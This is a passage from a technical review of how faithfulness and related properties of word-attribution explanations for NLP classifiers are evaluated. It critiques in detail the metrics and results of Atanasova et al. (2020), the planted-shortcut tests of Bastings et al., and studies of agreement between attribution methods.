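Even with familiar inputs, sufficiency is hard to interpret. It subtracts the output for the highlight from the output for the full text, so it measures what the *other* words add. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) tested whether the words in highlights with good sufficiency scores are easy for a model to identify, and whether giving a classifier information about those words improves its predictions. The experiments confirmed neither expectation. The paper concludes that sufficiency captures the influence of the context outside the highlight and gives only relative information.

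In the experiments of Hase and colleagues, the best search method reached an average sufficiency of −20.76 points on Evidence Inference, a dataset of reports on medical trials, which means the model was far more confident in its prediction with most of the report missing. Some of this extra confidence may be a response to unfamiliar text, but the score was almost the same, −20.33, after Counterfactual Training. The rest of the report evidently contained words that counted against the prediction. An account of how the model reached its output from the full report would have to include those words, but leaving them out of the highlight improves sufficiency.

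A positive sufficiency score is ambiguous as well. The score is 0.05 if the model gives a class a probability of 0.95 from the full text and 0.90 from the highlighted words alone, but it is also 0.05 if those probabilities are 0.55 and 0.50. The highlighted words alone are enough for a confident prediction in the first case but not in the second.

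## Four further diagnostic properties

Classifiers can still make high-confidence predictions after most of their input is removed, even when the remaining words look like nonsense to people. Atanasova and colleagues cited this finding from earlier work as a reason not to rely on masking alone. Alongside AUC-TP, they measured four other properties of each attribution method.

| Property | What it compares | Measure | Better | Bearing on faithfulness |
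|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rationales | Word scores and annotated words | Mean average precision | Higher | None directly |
| Confidence indication | Word scores for each class and the model's confidence | Mean absolute error | Lower | Partial |
| Rationale consistency | Two models on one input: activations and word scores | Spearman correlation | Higher | Yes, if activations reflect reasoning |
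| Dataset consistency | Two inputs to one model: activations and word scores | Spearman correlation | Higher | Yes, on the same condition |

### Agreement with human rationales

To measure human agreement, one sorts the words of a text by their score for the correct class and goes down the list. At each annotated word, one notes the precision, which is the share of words so far that annotators marked. The mean of these values is the average precision (AP) for that text, and the mean over all *N* test inputs is the mean average precision (MAP):

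MAP = (1/*N*) × Σ AP(*w*ᵢ, *ω*ᵢ), summed over *i* = 1, …, *N*

Here *w*ᵢ contains a 1 for every annotated word and a 0 for every other word, and *ω*ᵢ contains the method's scores.

In the e-SNLI pair about the adult with the stick, the annotated words are "holds", "a", "stick" and "empty-handed". Suppose a method ranks "stick" first, "adult" second, "empty-handed" third, "walking" fourth, "holds" fifth and "a" sixth. The precision is 1/1 at "stick", 2/3 at "empty-handed", 3/5 at "holds" and 4/6 at "a". The mean of these four values is the AP, about 0.73. A ranking with the four annotated words at the top would have an AP of 1.

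The chance level depends on what share of the words the annotators marked. In the study's tweets, they marked about 10 of 20.5 tokens on average, and random scores reached a MAP of 0.573. In its film reviews, they marked about 56 of 835 tokens, and random scores reached 0.079. On e-SNLI, random scores reached 0.297. A MAP of 0.5 is therefore well above chance on e-SNLI but below chance on the tweets.

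Atanasova and colleagues assume that users find an explanation easier to understand if it agrees with human rationales, but treat agreement as separate from faithfulness. For the classifier that ignores the premise and reacts only to "empty-handed", a faithful method gives that word a high score and the other 13 words scores near zero. If the other annotated words happen to rank 5th, 9th and 13th, the AP is only 0.51. An unfaithful method that also gives high scores to "holds a stick" could get an AP of 1.

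The study also applied each method to untrained networks with random weights. On e-SNLI, the Saliency method had a MAP of 0.502 on trained LSTMs and 0.411 on untrained ones, so more than half of its advantage over chance was present without training. This may be because a word's position affects both its gradient and how likely annotators are to mark it.

Low agreement can also reveal a fault in the model rather than the explanation. *ICE* (2026), a framework for evaluating explanations of large language models, warns that a faithful explanation doesn't show that the model reasons correctly, since the model may rely on spurious correlations.

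### Rationales from different groups of annotators

Measuring human agreement assumes that there is a single set of right words. In another Copenhagen study, *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) examined whether that set depends on who marks the words. They recruited Black, Latino and white annotators and divided each group into people under 36 and people over 37. After excluding people who failed an attention check or whose stated age or ethnicity did not match the recruitment data, they had 744 annotators and 7,458 annotations.

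The annotators worked on 480 sentences from customer reviews (DynaSent), 263 sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and 500 common-sense questions (CoS-E). They chose a label themselves and then marked the words that supported it, whereas annotators for most rationale datasets are given the correct label. One person from each of the six groups annotated each item. Because different labels lead to different rationales, Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales only where all six people had chosen the same label. That left 209 items from DynaSent, 152 from SST-2 and 161 from CoS-E.

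They then trained 16 Transformer models on the tasks and extracted highlights with two attribution methods. Attention Rollout accumulates attention weights across layers, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network to the words. Each highlight contained the same share of words as the relevant group of annotators had marked on average. They measured agreement with token-F1, the F1 score for the overlap between the highlight and the words the annotator marked. If a highlight has two words and both are among the four that an annotator marked, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

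White annotators' rationales were on average the most similar to those of other groups, and young Black annotators' rationales tended to be the least similar. On the two sentiment datasets, the models' highlights agreed better with older annotators than with younger ones in every ethnic group, except for white annotators on SST-2. There were no large group differences on the common-sense questions. With LRP, the average token-F1 over the 16 models was 0.29, and the average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054.

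A gap of that size is nearly a fifth of the average score, but it may partly reflect how many words people marked and not which ones. If a highlight and a rationale each cover 30% of a text at random, the expected F1 is about 0.30. Groups that mark more words therefore start from a higher chance level. The average rationale lengths, as percentages of the text, were:

| Annotators | DynaSent, older | DynaSent, younger | SST-2, older | SST-2, younger |
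|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 33.7 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 25.1 |
| Latino | 31.5 | 29.8 | 30.7 | 27.8 |
| White | 34.7 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 32.7 |

Older annotators marked more words in every comparison except the one among white annotators on SST-2, which was also the exception for agreement with models. On SST-2, the difference in length between the longest and shortest rationales would alone produce a gap of roughly 0.076 between the scores of random highlights. The average score of 0.29 is also close to what random highlights of these lengths would get.

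The study also lacks a baseline for disagreement within groups. It has one annotation per group for each item, so it cannot show whether two older white annotators agree more with each other than with a younger one. The 16 models do not independently confirm the age pattern, because the comparison uses the same annotations for all of them.

In the data, people who agree on a label often justify it with different words, so a MAP score against one set of annotations depends partly on who supplied them. Faithfulness is independent of the annotators because they do not affect how the classifier reached its output.

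### Confidence indication

An attribution method can score the same word separately for each class. If a model detects strong evidence for its predicted class, Atanasova and colleagues expect the relevant words to have high positive scores for that class and strongly negative scores for the others. If the model's confidence (the probability it gives to the predicted class) is low, they expect no word to have a high score for any class. The explanation alone should then be enough to estimate the model's confidence.

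For each word, they subtract its score for every other class from its score for the predicted class. With two classes, this gives one difference per word. With more classes, they take the largest, smallest and average difference for each word, then sum each of these over all the words. The following figures are an invented example for a model that predicts contradiction.

| | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Largest difference | Smallest difference | Average difference |
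|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stick" | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| "empty-handed" | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Total | | | | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.35 |

A logistic regression, a simple model whose output lies between 0 and 1, learns to predict the confidence from these totals. If it predicts 0.90 and the actual confidence is 0.95, the error is 0.05. The score for a method is the mean absolute error (MAE) over the test inputs:

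MAE = (1/*N*) × Σ |*p*ᵢ − LR(totalsᵢ)|, summed over *i* = 1, …, *N*

where *p*ᵢ is the model's confidence on input *i* and LR is the regression.

Some models, including BERT, were nearly always confident, so the regression could do well by predicting the average confidence every time. On e-SNLI, even random word scores had an error of only 0.087. Atanasova and colleagues therefore also trained the regression after repeating the rarer examples until each tenth of the confidence scale was equally common. The error for random scores rose to 0.276, which left more room for informative explanations to do better.

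The idea resembles forward simulation, a test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, in which people try to predict a model's decision from the input and the explanation. Here the regression makes the prediction instead, using only the explanation.

Confidence indication is only partly a test of faithfulness. The totals do not depend on which word has which scores, so an explanation could predict the model's confidence perfectly and still be wrong about every word. For example, if "stick" and "adult" exchanged all their scores, the totals would stay the same but the wrong word would be highlighted.

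The design also favours some attribution methods. Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, as the two scores of 0.4 did for the film review, so their totals contain the confidence almost by construction. Methods that take the L2 norm of the slopes are at a disadvantage when a task has two classes whose probabilities add up to 1. The slopes for one class are then the negatives of the slopes for the other, so each word gets the same score for both classes. The differences between these scores are all zero and contain no information about confidence.

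### Rationale consistency

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec had earlier proposed comparing the explanations of different models that make the same prediction. This test would penalise a faithful method whenever two models reached the same prediction in different ways.

Atanasova and colleagues therefore compare activations, the numbers that a network's units produce for a given input. They argue that activations reveal more of a model's reasoning than its prediction does. For each architecture, they trained five models from different random seeds. They also added five untrained models with random weights to ensure that some pairs differ widely.

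For two models *s* and *p* and one input *x*, they calculate two distances:

activation distance = average of |activations of *s* for *x* − activations of *p* for *x*|

explanation distance = average of |word scores for *s* − word scores for *p*|

Rationale consistency is Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) between how much a pair's activations differ and how much its explanations differ. It is 1 if pairs with more different activations always have more different explanations, and around 0 if there is no such relationship. The correlation uses only the order of these differences, so they don't have to rise in proportion to each other.

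Suppose that A, B and C are trained models, U is an untrained one, and an attribution method gives three words of the e-SNLI pair these invented scores:

| Model | "stick" | "empty-handed" | "adult" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| U | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The explanation distance between A and B is (0.1 + 0.0 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.07. The following comparison of four pairs of models uses invented activation distances.

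| Pair | Activation distance | Rank | Explanation distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 |
| A and B | 0.15 | 2 | 0.07 | 1 |
| B and U | 0.55 | 3 | 0.57 | 3 |
| A and U | 0.60 | 4 | 0.63 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 1 for two pairs and by 0 for the others, so the squared differences add up to 2. With four pairs, ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.80. The study uses the same arithmetic to calculate the correlation over its test inputs.

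The method in this example gets a high score even though it puts the two pairs of trained models in the wrong order. It only has to give trained and untrained networks clearly different explanations, which is much easier than detecting differences between trained ones.

Random word scores should have a correlation near zero, and in most of the study's experiments they did. But with the CNN on film reviews, the correlation reached 0.426. Random scores contain no information about a model's reasoning, so something else must have affected both distances. Review length is a possible cause, though the study did not investigate it.

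### Activation distance as a measure of reasoning

Rationale consistency is evidence of faithfulness only if a larger activation distance means a larger difference in reasoning. This is not always true. For example, a network with two hidden units might have activations of 0.9 and 0.1 for some input. Swapping the units along with all their connections changes the activations to 0.1 and 0.9 but leaves the calculation the same. The activation distance between the two versions is 0.8, although their reasoning is identical.

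The description in the 2020 paper could also mean averaging the activations before subtracting. Both versions would then have an average of 0.5, and the distance would correctly be zero. But a network with activations of 0.5 and 0.5 would have the same average, even if it worked quite differently.

Networks trained from different starting weights seem to hold similar information in different forms. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) joined parts of convolutional networks that had the same architecture but different starting weights. In many cases, the joined network avoided a significant loss of performance with only a single linear layer between the parts, which can rescale, mix and shift activations. If the distance between two networks is measured by subtracting their activations, it will include these differences in form.

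This should matter less for BERT, because all its trained versions start from the same pre-trained weights, so each unit probably has a similar role in all of them. The CNNs and LSTMs start with random weights in every layer after the word embeddings. A rationale consistency of 0.5 may therefore mean something different for each architecture.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied how a network's function relates to its internal representations, using mathematical analysis of two-layer linear networks and simulations of nonlinear ones. They found that networks can compute the same function with different representations, and different functions with similar representations. However, networks that tolerate random changes to their parameters must use task-specific representations.

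*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, concludes that one cannot generally expect similarity of outputs and similarity of representations to correlate. The exception is models whose outputs differ greatly, which must also differ internally at some layer unless the final classification layer accounts for the difference. Activation distance is therefore most trustworthy for the pairs of models that are easiest to tell apart, such as a trained and an untrained network.

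*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reaches a more favourable result with a different definition. It treats two representations as similar if they are functionally similar for reconstructing the input, and proves that they are then functionally similar for every task derived from that input. But this definition concerns the information extractable from activations, not the numerical distance between them. Two networks may also both retain the information about the stick while only one uses it to predict contradiction.

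### Dataset consistency

Dataset consistency uses the same correlation for pairs of inputs to a single model. If the model has similar activations for two inputs, their explanations should be similar too. This is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's prediction assumption, but it compares activations instead of outputs. Comparing all pairs would take too long, so Atanasova and colleagues used the 2,000 pairs from each dataset with the most words in common and another 2,000 chosen at random from the rest.

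With only one model, each unit has the same role for both inputs, so exchanged units are no longer a problem. But the two inputs contain different words, and the formula subtracts their scores without specifying which words to pair. If we pair them by position, adding "Today" to the start of a sentence shifts every other word by one place, so the explanation distance could be large even if each word kept its score.

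Shared words can also produce a correlation that has nothing to do with reasoning. For example, a method could ignore the model and give each word a fixed score from a dictionary. Two nearly identical sentences would get nearly identical explanations and would probably have similar activations, so the method could have a positive dataset consistency. The fault would show in its rationale consistency, because the method would give every model the same explanation for a given input. The explanation distance would therefore always be zero, however much the activations differed.

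## The 2020 comparison and where its criteria disagreed

Atanasova and colleagues used these properties to look for attribution methods that work well across tasks and models. Earlier comparisons had usually varied at most two of method type, task and model architecture, while this study varied all three. It concluded that gradient-based explanations were best for every model and every task, but the detailed results support a narrower claim.

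### Design

The study used three datasets with human rationales: e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and Tweet Sentiment Extraction. In the tweet dataset, models classify each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. One negative example is "im soo bored...im deffo missing my music channels". Movie Reviews appears as "IMDB" in the paper's results tables, but it is not the much larger IMDB collection that other benchmarks use.

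| | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 549,367 | 1,399 | 21,983 |
| Test texts | 9,824 | 199 | 2,748 |
| Average length in tokens | 27.4 | 834.9 | 20.5 |
| F1, BERT | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.781 |
| F1, CNN | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.730 |
| F1, LSTM | 0.793 | 0.567 | 0.727 |

Atanasova and colleagues used five seeds for each combination of architecture and dataset, which gave them 45 trained models and 45 untrained copies. They applied all nine variants of the attribution methods, as well as random word scores, to both sets.

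Results on Movie Reviews deserve the least weight. With 199 test texts, a single review changes accuracy by half a percentage point. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so it presumably never processed the end of many reviews. The LSTM barely learned the task, scoring an F1 of 0.567 compared with 0.363 for its untrained copies. Atanasova and colleagues attribute its poor performance to the length of the reviews.

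### The overall scores

To summarise the results, they scaled the measures of all the properties to a range from 0 to 1 and averaged them. The means for BERT were:

| Method | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Saliency, average | 0.772 | 0.671 | 0.707 |
| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
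| InputXGradient, average | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| InputXGradient, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Guided Backpropagation, average | 0.468 | 0.236 | 0.287 |
| Guided Backpropagation, L2 norm | 0.782 | 0.676 | 0.685 |
| Random | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

An L2 variant of a gradient-based method came first in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. InputXGradient came first in four of these, Saliency in two and Guided Backpropagation in one. LIME came first in the other two, on e-SNLI with BERT and on the tweets with the CNN.

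Atanasova and colleagues support their conclusion by noting that a gradient-based method was always best or second-best. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because six of the nine variants are gradient-based. If the variants were ranked at random, at least one gradient-based variant would be in the top two 11 times out of 12, and this would happen in all nine settings almost half the time. The L2 variants' seven wins are more informative, since the three L2 variants would win only three settings on average by chance.

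The averaged variants mostly score lower. On e-SNLI with BERT, InputXGradient falls from 0.796 with the L2 norm to 0.364 with the average, which is below all three methods that don't use gradients. Guided Backpropagation falls from 0.782 to 0.468. Only Saliency keeps its score when averaged, probably because the software takes absolute values first. The conclusion that gradient-based methods are best therefore applies only to methods that discard the signs of the gradients.

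Seven overall scores were below the random baseline, all on Movie Reviews. Four of them were for BERT, where random word scores had a mean of 0.517, compared with 0.323 for Occlusion. Faithfulness and dataset consistency help to explain these low scores. For BERT on Movie Reviews, random scores beat eight of the nine variants on each property. The random baseline has no information about the model, so when it does this well, the measures cannot be separating good explanations from bad ones in that setting.

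### The faithfulness scores

An overall mean is a poor guide to faithfulness because it also counts agreement with human rationales and how well an explanation predicts the model's confidence. LIME had the best overall mean for the CNN on the tweets, at 0.681, but the worst faithfulness score of all nine variants.

AUC-TP measures how much performance remains as words are removed, so lower scores are better. Random rankings scored 56.05 on e-SNLI, 49.26 on Movie Reviews and 56.45 on the tweets.

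| Method | e-SNLI: BERT | CNN | LSTM | Movie Reviews: BERT | CNN | LSTM | Tweets: BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 48.14 | 56.16 | 51.93 | 59.04 | 59.09 | 44.41 | 42.17 | 65.78 | 54.95 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 56.05 | 51.78 | 51.05 | 65.84 | 59.69 | 44.05 | 52.99 | 64.72 | 53.97 |
| Occlusion | 55.24 | 54.32 | 54.73 | 69.00 | 59.86 | 45.01 | 52.23 | 61.17 | 48.68 |
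| Saliency, average | 37.98 | 34.26 | 38.29 | 49.32 | 49.61 | 35.98 | 39.20 | 35.70 | 37.20 |
| Saliency, L2 norm | 38.01 | 34.16 | 38.26 | 49.05 | 49.04 | 36.22 | 39.29 | 35.67 | 37.23 |
| InputXGradient, average | 56.98 | 47.06 | 49.52 | 64.47 | 62.05 | 43.57 | 55.52 | 64.45 | 48.71 |
| InputXGradient, L2 norm | 37.05 | 31.55 | 37.95 | 50.22 | 49.20 | 36.03 | 37.04 | 35.86 | 36.75 |
| Guided Backpropagation, average | 53.43 | 47.68 | 44.48 | 67.68 | 67.03 | 46.00 | 57.56 | 44.93 | 43.72 |
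| Guided Backpropagation, L2 norm | 38.01 | 34.16 | 38.17 | 49.47 | 49.80 | 35.87 | 39.26 | 35.60 | 37.21 |

The three L2 variants and averaged Saliency beat the five other variants in all nine settings, a much clearer pattern than in the overall means. If the averaged Saliency scores use absolute values, then all four leading variants discard the sign that shows whether a word supports or opposes the class, while the other five keep it. The study did not test whether this accounts for the difference.

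There is little reason to choose one of the four over the others. For BERT on e-SNLI, their scores range from 37.05 to 38.01, and each has a standard deviation of more than 2 across seeds. They are also not independent, since Saliency and Guided Backpropagation should start from the same gradients in BERT. On e-SNLI, the L2 variants of these two have the same average to two decimal places and the same standard deviation.

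LIME is less stable. The standard deviation of its score for BERT over the five seeds is 10.8 on e-SNLI and 7.89 on the tweets. On the tweets, LIME trails the L2 variant of InputXGradient by only about 5 points, so it may do as well as gradients for some trained copies of BERT.

On Movie Reviews, the best scores were 49.05 for BERT and 49.04 for the CNN, both almost equal to the random baseline of 49.26. BERT's best score had a standard deviation of 9.16. The masking test therefore provides no good evidence that any attribution method found the words that mattered to BERT in these long reviews.

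Another weakness of the comparisons with random scores is that Atanasova and colleagues report only one random score per dataset, without naming the model. A random ranking's area depends on the model, because models start from different levels of performance and lose it at different rates. The results for confidence indication suggest that the e-SNLI baseline came from BERT. Random scores had an error of 0.087 on that dataset, while every attribution method had an error of at least 0.103 with the CNN and LSTM. Even useless word scores should let the regression predict a model's average confidence, so it would be surprising if all nine methods did worse than random scores from the same model.

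One entry may be a mistake. Shapley Value Sampling on e-SNLI with BERT has a score of 56.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, the same figures as for random word scores. If someone copied the wrong line into the table, the method's real score is unknown.

The result for the CNN on the tweets does not depend on a random baseline. The CNN starts with an F1 score of 0.730, so the area would be 73 if masking never reduced its performance. LIME's area is 65.78, so the CNN kept most of its performance until most of the words had been masked in LIME's order. The area for the L2 variants is about 36.

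### Disagreement among the properties

Which method scores best depends heavily on the property. In the table below, IxG stands for InputXGradient, GBP for Guided Backpropagation, and Shapley for Shapley Value Sampling.

| Setting | Faithfulness | Human agreement | Confidence indication | Rationale consistency | Dataset consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, BERT | IxG (L2) | IxG (L2) | LIME | LIME | GBP (L2) |
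| e-SNLI, CNN | IxG (L2) | Saliency (both), GBP (L2) | Shapley | Saliency (L2), GBP (L2) | IxG (L2) |
| e-SNLI, LSTM | IxG (L2) | IxG (L2) | Shapley | LIME | LIME |
| Movie Reviews, BERT | Saliency (L2) | IxG (L2) | Shapley | IxG (average) | LIME |
| Movie Reviews, CNN | Saliency (L2) | LIME | IxG (average) | IxG (L2) | GBP (L2) |
| Movie Reviews, LSTM | GBP (L2) | IxG (L2) | Shapley | Occlusion | Occlusion |
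| Tweets, BERT | IxG (L2) | IxG (L2) | Shapley | Saliency (average) | LIME |
| Tweets, CNN | GBP (L2) | Saliency (average) | IxG (average) | LIME | Occlusion |
| Tweets, LSTM | IxG (L2) | GBP (L2) | Shapley | Saliency (average) | Occlusion |

**Confidence indication** and faithfulness never have the same top-scoring technique. Atanasova and colleagues expected Shapley Value Sampling, LIME and Occlusion to do well on confidence indication because all three derive their scores from changes in the model's confidence. Averaged InputXGradient, which did poorly on faithfulness, was the best predictor of the CNN's confidence on two datasets.

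The CNN results on Movie Reviews show why discarding signs can be a disadvantage. Averaged InputXGradient had an error of 0.071, but all three L2 variants had 0.130, the same as random scores. One would expect the L2 variants to do no better than random in a task with two classes, which Movie Reviews appears to be. The paper also mentions a neutral class, but the untrained models' F1 of about 0.333 is what one gets by always guessing one of two equally common classes.

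The method that scores best on **rationale consistency** is never the one that scores best on faithfulness either, although both criteria are meant to reflect the model's reasoning. On e-SNLI, for example, the gap is trivial for the CNN, where the best correlation is 0.819 and InputXGradient with the L2 norm has 0.816. It is substantial for BERT, where LIME has a correlation of 0.519 and InputXGradient with the L2 norm has 0.311.

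Atanasova and colleagues write that Occlusion was best for the LSTM on all three tasks and suggest that simple perturbation methods may suit recurrent models. But their table shows this only for Movie Reviews, the task the LSTM barely learned. On e-SNLI, LIME scored 0.700 and Occlusion 0.697. On the tweets, Occlusion came seventh out of nine.

The ranking changes again under **dataset consistency**, where LIME leads in three settings and Occlusion in three. This contradicts the paper's statement that these methods were worse than gradients on every property except confidence indication. The correlations are often low. For the CNN on the tweets, Occlusion leads with only 0.041, and the L2 variants have correlations of about −0.1.

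The dataset consistency table also contains a probable error. For BERT on e-SNLI, it lists correlations of 0.027 and 0.404 for the L2 variants of Saliency and Guided Backpropagation, although the two methods have matching scores for faithfulness, human agreement and rationale consistency. Their overall means, 0.781 and 0.782, could hardly be so close if their dataset consistency differed that much.

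Human agreement and faithfulness are easier to reconcile, although Atanasova and colleagues warn that a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other. For the CNN on the tweets, Shapley Value Sampling had a MAP of 0.789, well above the random baseline of 0.573, but its faithfulness score of 64.72 was one of the worst. The L2 variant of InputXGradient had a slightly lower MAP, 0.774, and a much better faithfulness score, 35.86.

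But methods that score well on faithfulness often score well on human agreement too. On e-SNLI with BERT, the four variants with the best faithfulness scores also have the four highest human agreement scores. The study can therefore show that measuring human agreement cannot replace a faithfulness test, but not that the two properties are unrelated.

The study also suggests that better models agree more with people, because BERT had higher MAP scores than the other architectures. On the tweets, however, the CNN's highest MAP was 0.816 and BERT's was 0.774, although BERT was the more accurate classifier.

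### Whether CNNs are easier to explain

Atanasova and colleagues report that CNN explanations were the most faithful for seven of the nine variants and suggest that this is because CNNs are simple and have relatively few units. The table of faithfulness scores does not quite match this report, since the CNN has the lowest area for six variants on e-SNLI, four on the tweets and none on Movie Reviews, where the LSTM has the lowest area for all nine.

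The LSTM's apparent success on Movie Reviews reveals a flaw in the comparison, because a model's area depends on its starting performance as well as on the ranking. The LSTM started from an F1 score of 0.567, so even a useless ranking could hardly give it an area above 57. BERT started from 0.856, so its performance could fall much further.

If the table gives areas under remaining F1, the best areas of lost F1 on Movie Reviews are 36.6 for BERT, 28.3 for the CNN and 20.8 for the LSTM. A larger area of lost F1 is better, so the order of the models is reversed. On this reading, BERT scores best in 24 of the 27 combinations of variant and dataset, the LSTM in two and the CNN in one.

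This does not show that BERT is the easiest to explain, because lost performance favours models that start high, just as remaining performance favours models that start low. Edin and colleagues found the same kind of problem with AOPC, whose attainable range depends on the model. A fair comparison would at least have to measure that range for each model. The 2020 study did not, so its claim about CNNs is unsupported.

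### Contrary rankings from planted shortcuts

ERASER had already ranked LIME above gradients on e-SNLI. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) list both ERASER and the 2020 study among works that used different proxies for the ground truth and reached different recommendations. They show how sharply methods can disagree using one film review and one BERT model. The word "eastwood" scored highest of all the words by the L2 norm of the gradient, but lowest by both LIME and the product of input and gradient.

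To find out which method is right, they created models for which they knew the most important words. The procedure has four main steps:

1. Invent special tokens that don't occur in the original dataset, and a rule by which they determine the label.
2. Insert the tokens into copies of some texts, label the copies by the rule, and add them to the training data. The dataset grows by 20%.
3. Train a model on the mixed data and check that it gets nearly 100% on a test set in which every label follows the rule. A model trained on the original data should do no better than chance on that set.
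4. Apply each attribution method and calculate its precision, which is the share of the rule's tokens that it ranks at the top.

They used three kinds of rule. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token counts only if another special token is present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label, so that "#0 … #1" means one class and "#1 … #0" the other. For the two-token rules, they added one of the tokens to ordinary texts without changing the label, so a model could not succeed by reacting to either token alone.

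Bastings and colleagues tested these rules on SST-2, the large IMDB dataset and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The figures below are average precisions over the three datasets. LIME used 3,000 altered versions of each text, with removed words replaced by an unknown-word token.

| Model and method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient with L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
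| BERT, input times gradient | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LSTM, gradient with L2 norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The gradient with the L2 norm is the same method as the L2 variant of Saliency. "Input times gradient" sums the products for each word and the averaged version of InputXGradient takes their mean, so both rank words in the same order.

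For BERT, the results agree with the 2020 masking test. The L2 norm is very good, LIME is worse, and the signed sum of products is poor. This ranking is the best-supported result of the 2020 comparison because two tests with quite different weaknesses agree on it.

For the LSTM, the order is reversed. The masking test put the L2 variant of Saliency ahead of LIME and averaged InputXGradient on all three datasets. With planted shortcuts, LIME beat the L2 variant on eight of the nine combinations of rule and dataset and tied it on the ninth. A precision of about 0.5 on a two-token rule typically means that the method found only one of the tokens. In the toxicity data with the token-in-context rule, a reader had to go down to the 26th word of the L2 ranking, on average, to find both tokens.

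Bastings and colleagues hypothesize that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Planted tokens are a more reliable standard than masked text, but only for the one or two most important words and for an artificial rule. All of Bastings and colleagues' results come from a single training run, while Atanasova and colleagues used five. The two studies leave open which method is most faithful for LSTMs on ordinary text.

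Bastings and colleagues also found that seemingly minor settings can decide the outcome. For BERT, averaging the signed gradients gave precisions between 0.34 and 0.46, while summing their absolute values did as well as taking the L2 norm. Summing absolute values ranks words the same way as averaging them, so the name "averaged Saliency" could refer to either procedure.

This ambiguity affected later work. According to Bastings and colleagues, a study by Pezeshkpour and others cited the 2020 paper for its own use of averaged gradients, and the study's method found planted single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12 to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to the signed average. Averaged Saliency had done as well as the L2 version in the 2020 study, so readers had no warning that another implementation of the same description might fail.

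### Agreement between methods

Some researchers had tried to avoid the need for a known answer by checking whether a new method agreed with established ones. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) examined this practice in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* by comparing attention weights and five attribution methods on two sentiment datasets and three datasets of sentence pairs. Their models were DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and an LSTM that reads text in both directions. For each pair of methods, they calculated Kendall's rank correlation over all the words in a text and averaged it over 500 texts.

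For DistilBERT, LIME correlated only weakly with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. The correlation was 0.105 on IMDB and 0.153 on SNLI. A correlation of 0.105 means the two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. LIME and DeepLIFT had a correlation of 0.003 on a dataset of paired questions. Even closely related methods, such as Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP that builds on it, had correlations of only 0.39 to 0.55. Agreement was substantially higher for the LSTM.

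Such figures can exaggerate the disagreement, because the correlation gives the order of two unimportant words as much weight as the order of two important ones. In a text of 27 words, two methods might agree perfectly on the top two words and order the other 25 at random. Of the 351 pairs of words, the methods would agree on the order of the 51 that include a top-two word, while agreements and disagreements on the other 300 would tend to cancel out. The correlation would be 51/351 on average, or about 0.145, nearly the same as the 0.153 on SNLI. Bastings and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only the top of the ranking.

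Neely and colleagues argue that no method has been shown to be a suitable standard for the others, and they do not rank the methods. How well each one performs depends on the model, the task and the test, they argue, citing the 2020 study as evidence. Two methods can also agree because they share a fault or because they make nearly the same calculation, as Saliency and Guided Backpropagation do on BERT.

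As an alternative, Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition for the task. This would select for plausibility. If BERT had learned to rely on a planted token, people would probably prefer an explanation that highlighted sensible words over one that correctly highlighted the token.

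## Comparing highlighted words, word pairs and phrase pairs

Most attribution methods score words one at a time, but in natural language inference and fact-checking the label depends on how two texts relate. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) gives the example of the premise "Two women are running" and the hypothesis "Two men are walking". A highlight explanation for the label "contradiction" could take three forms.

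| Form | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Words | "women", "running", "men", "walking" |
| Word pairs | "women" and "men"; "running" and "walking" |
| Phrase pairs | "two women" and "two men"; "are running" and "are walking" |

As with "stick" and "empty-handed", the word "men" supports a contradiction only because of a word in the other sentence, and a single score cannot show that dependence. The list of four words is consistent both with a model that compared the two sentences and with one that reacted to each word separately. Word pairs are a more specific claim about what the model did. Phrase pairs are easier to read, but they include words such as "two" that may not have affected the model's prediction.

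### Phrase pairs marked by people

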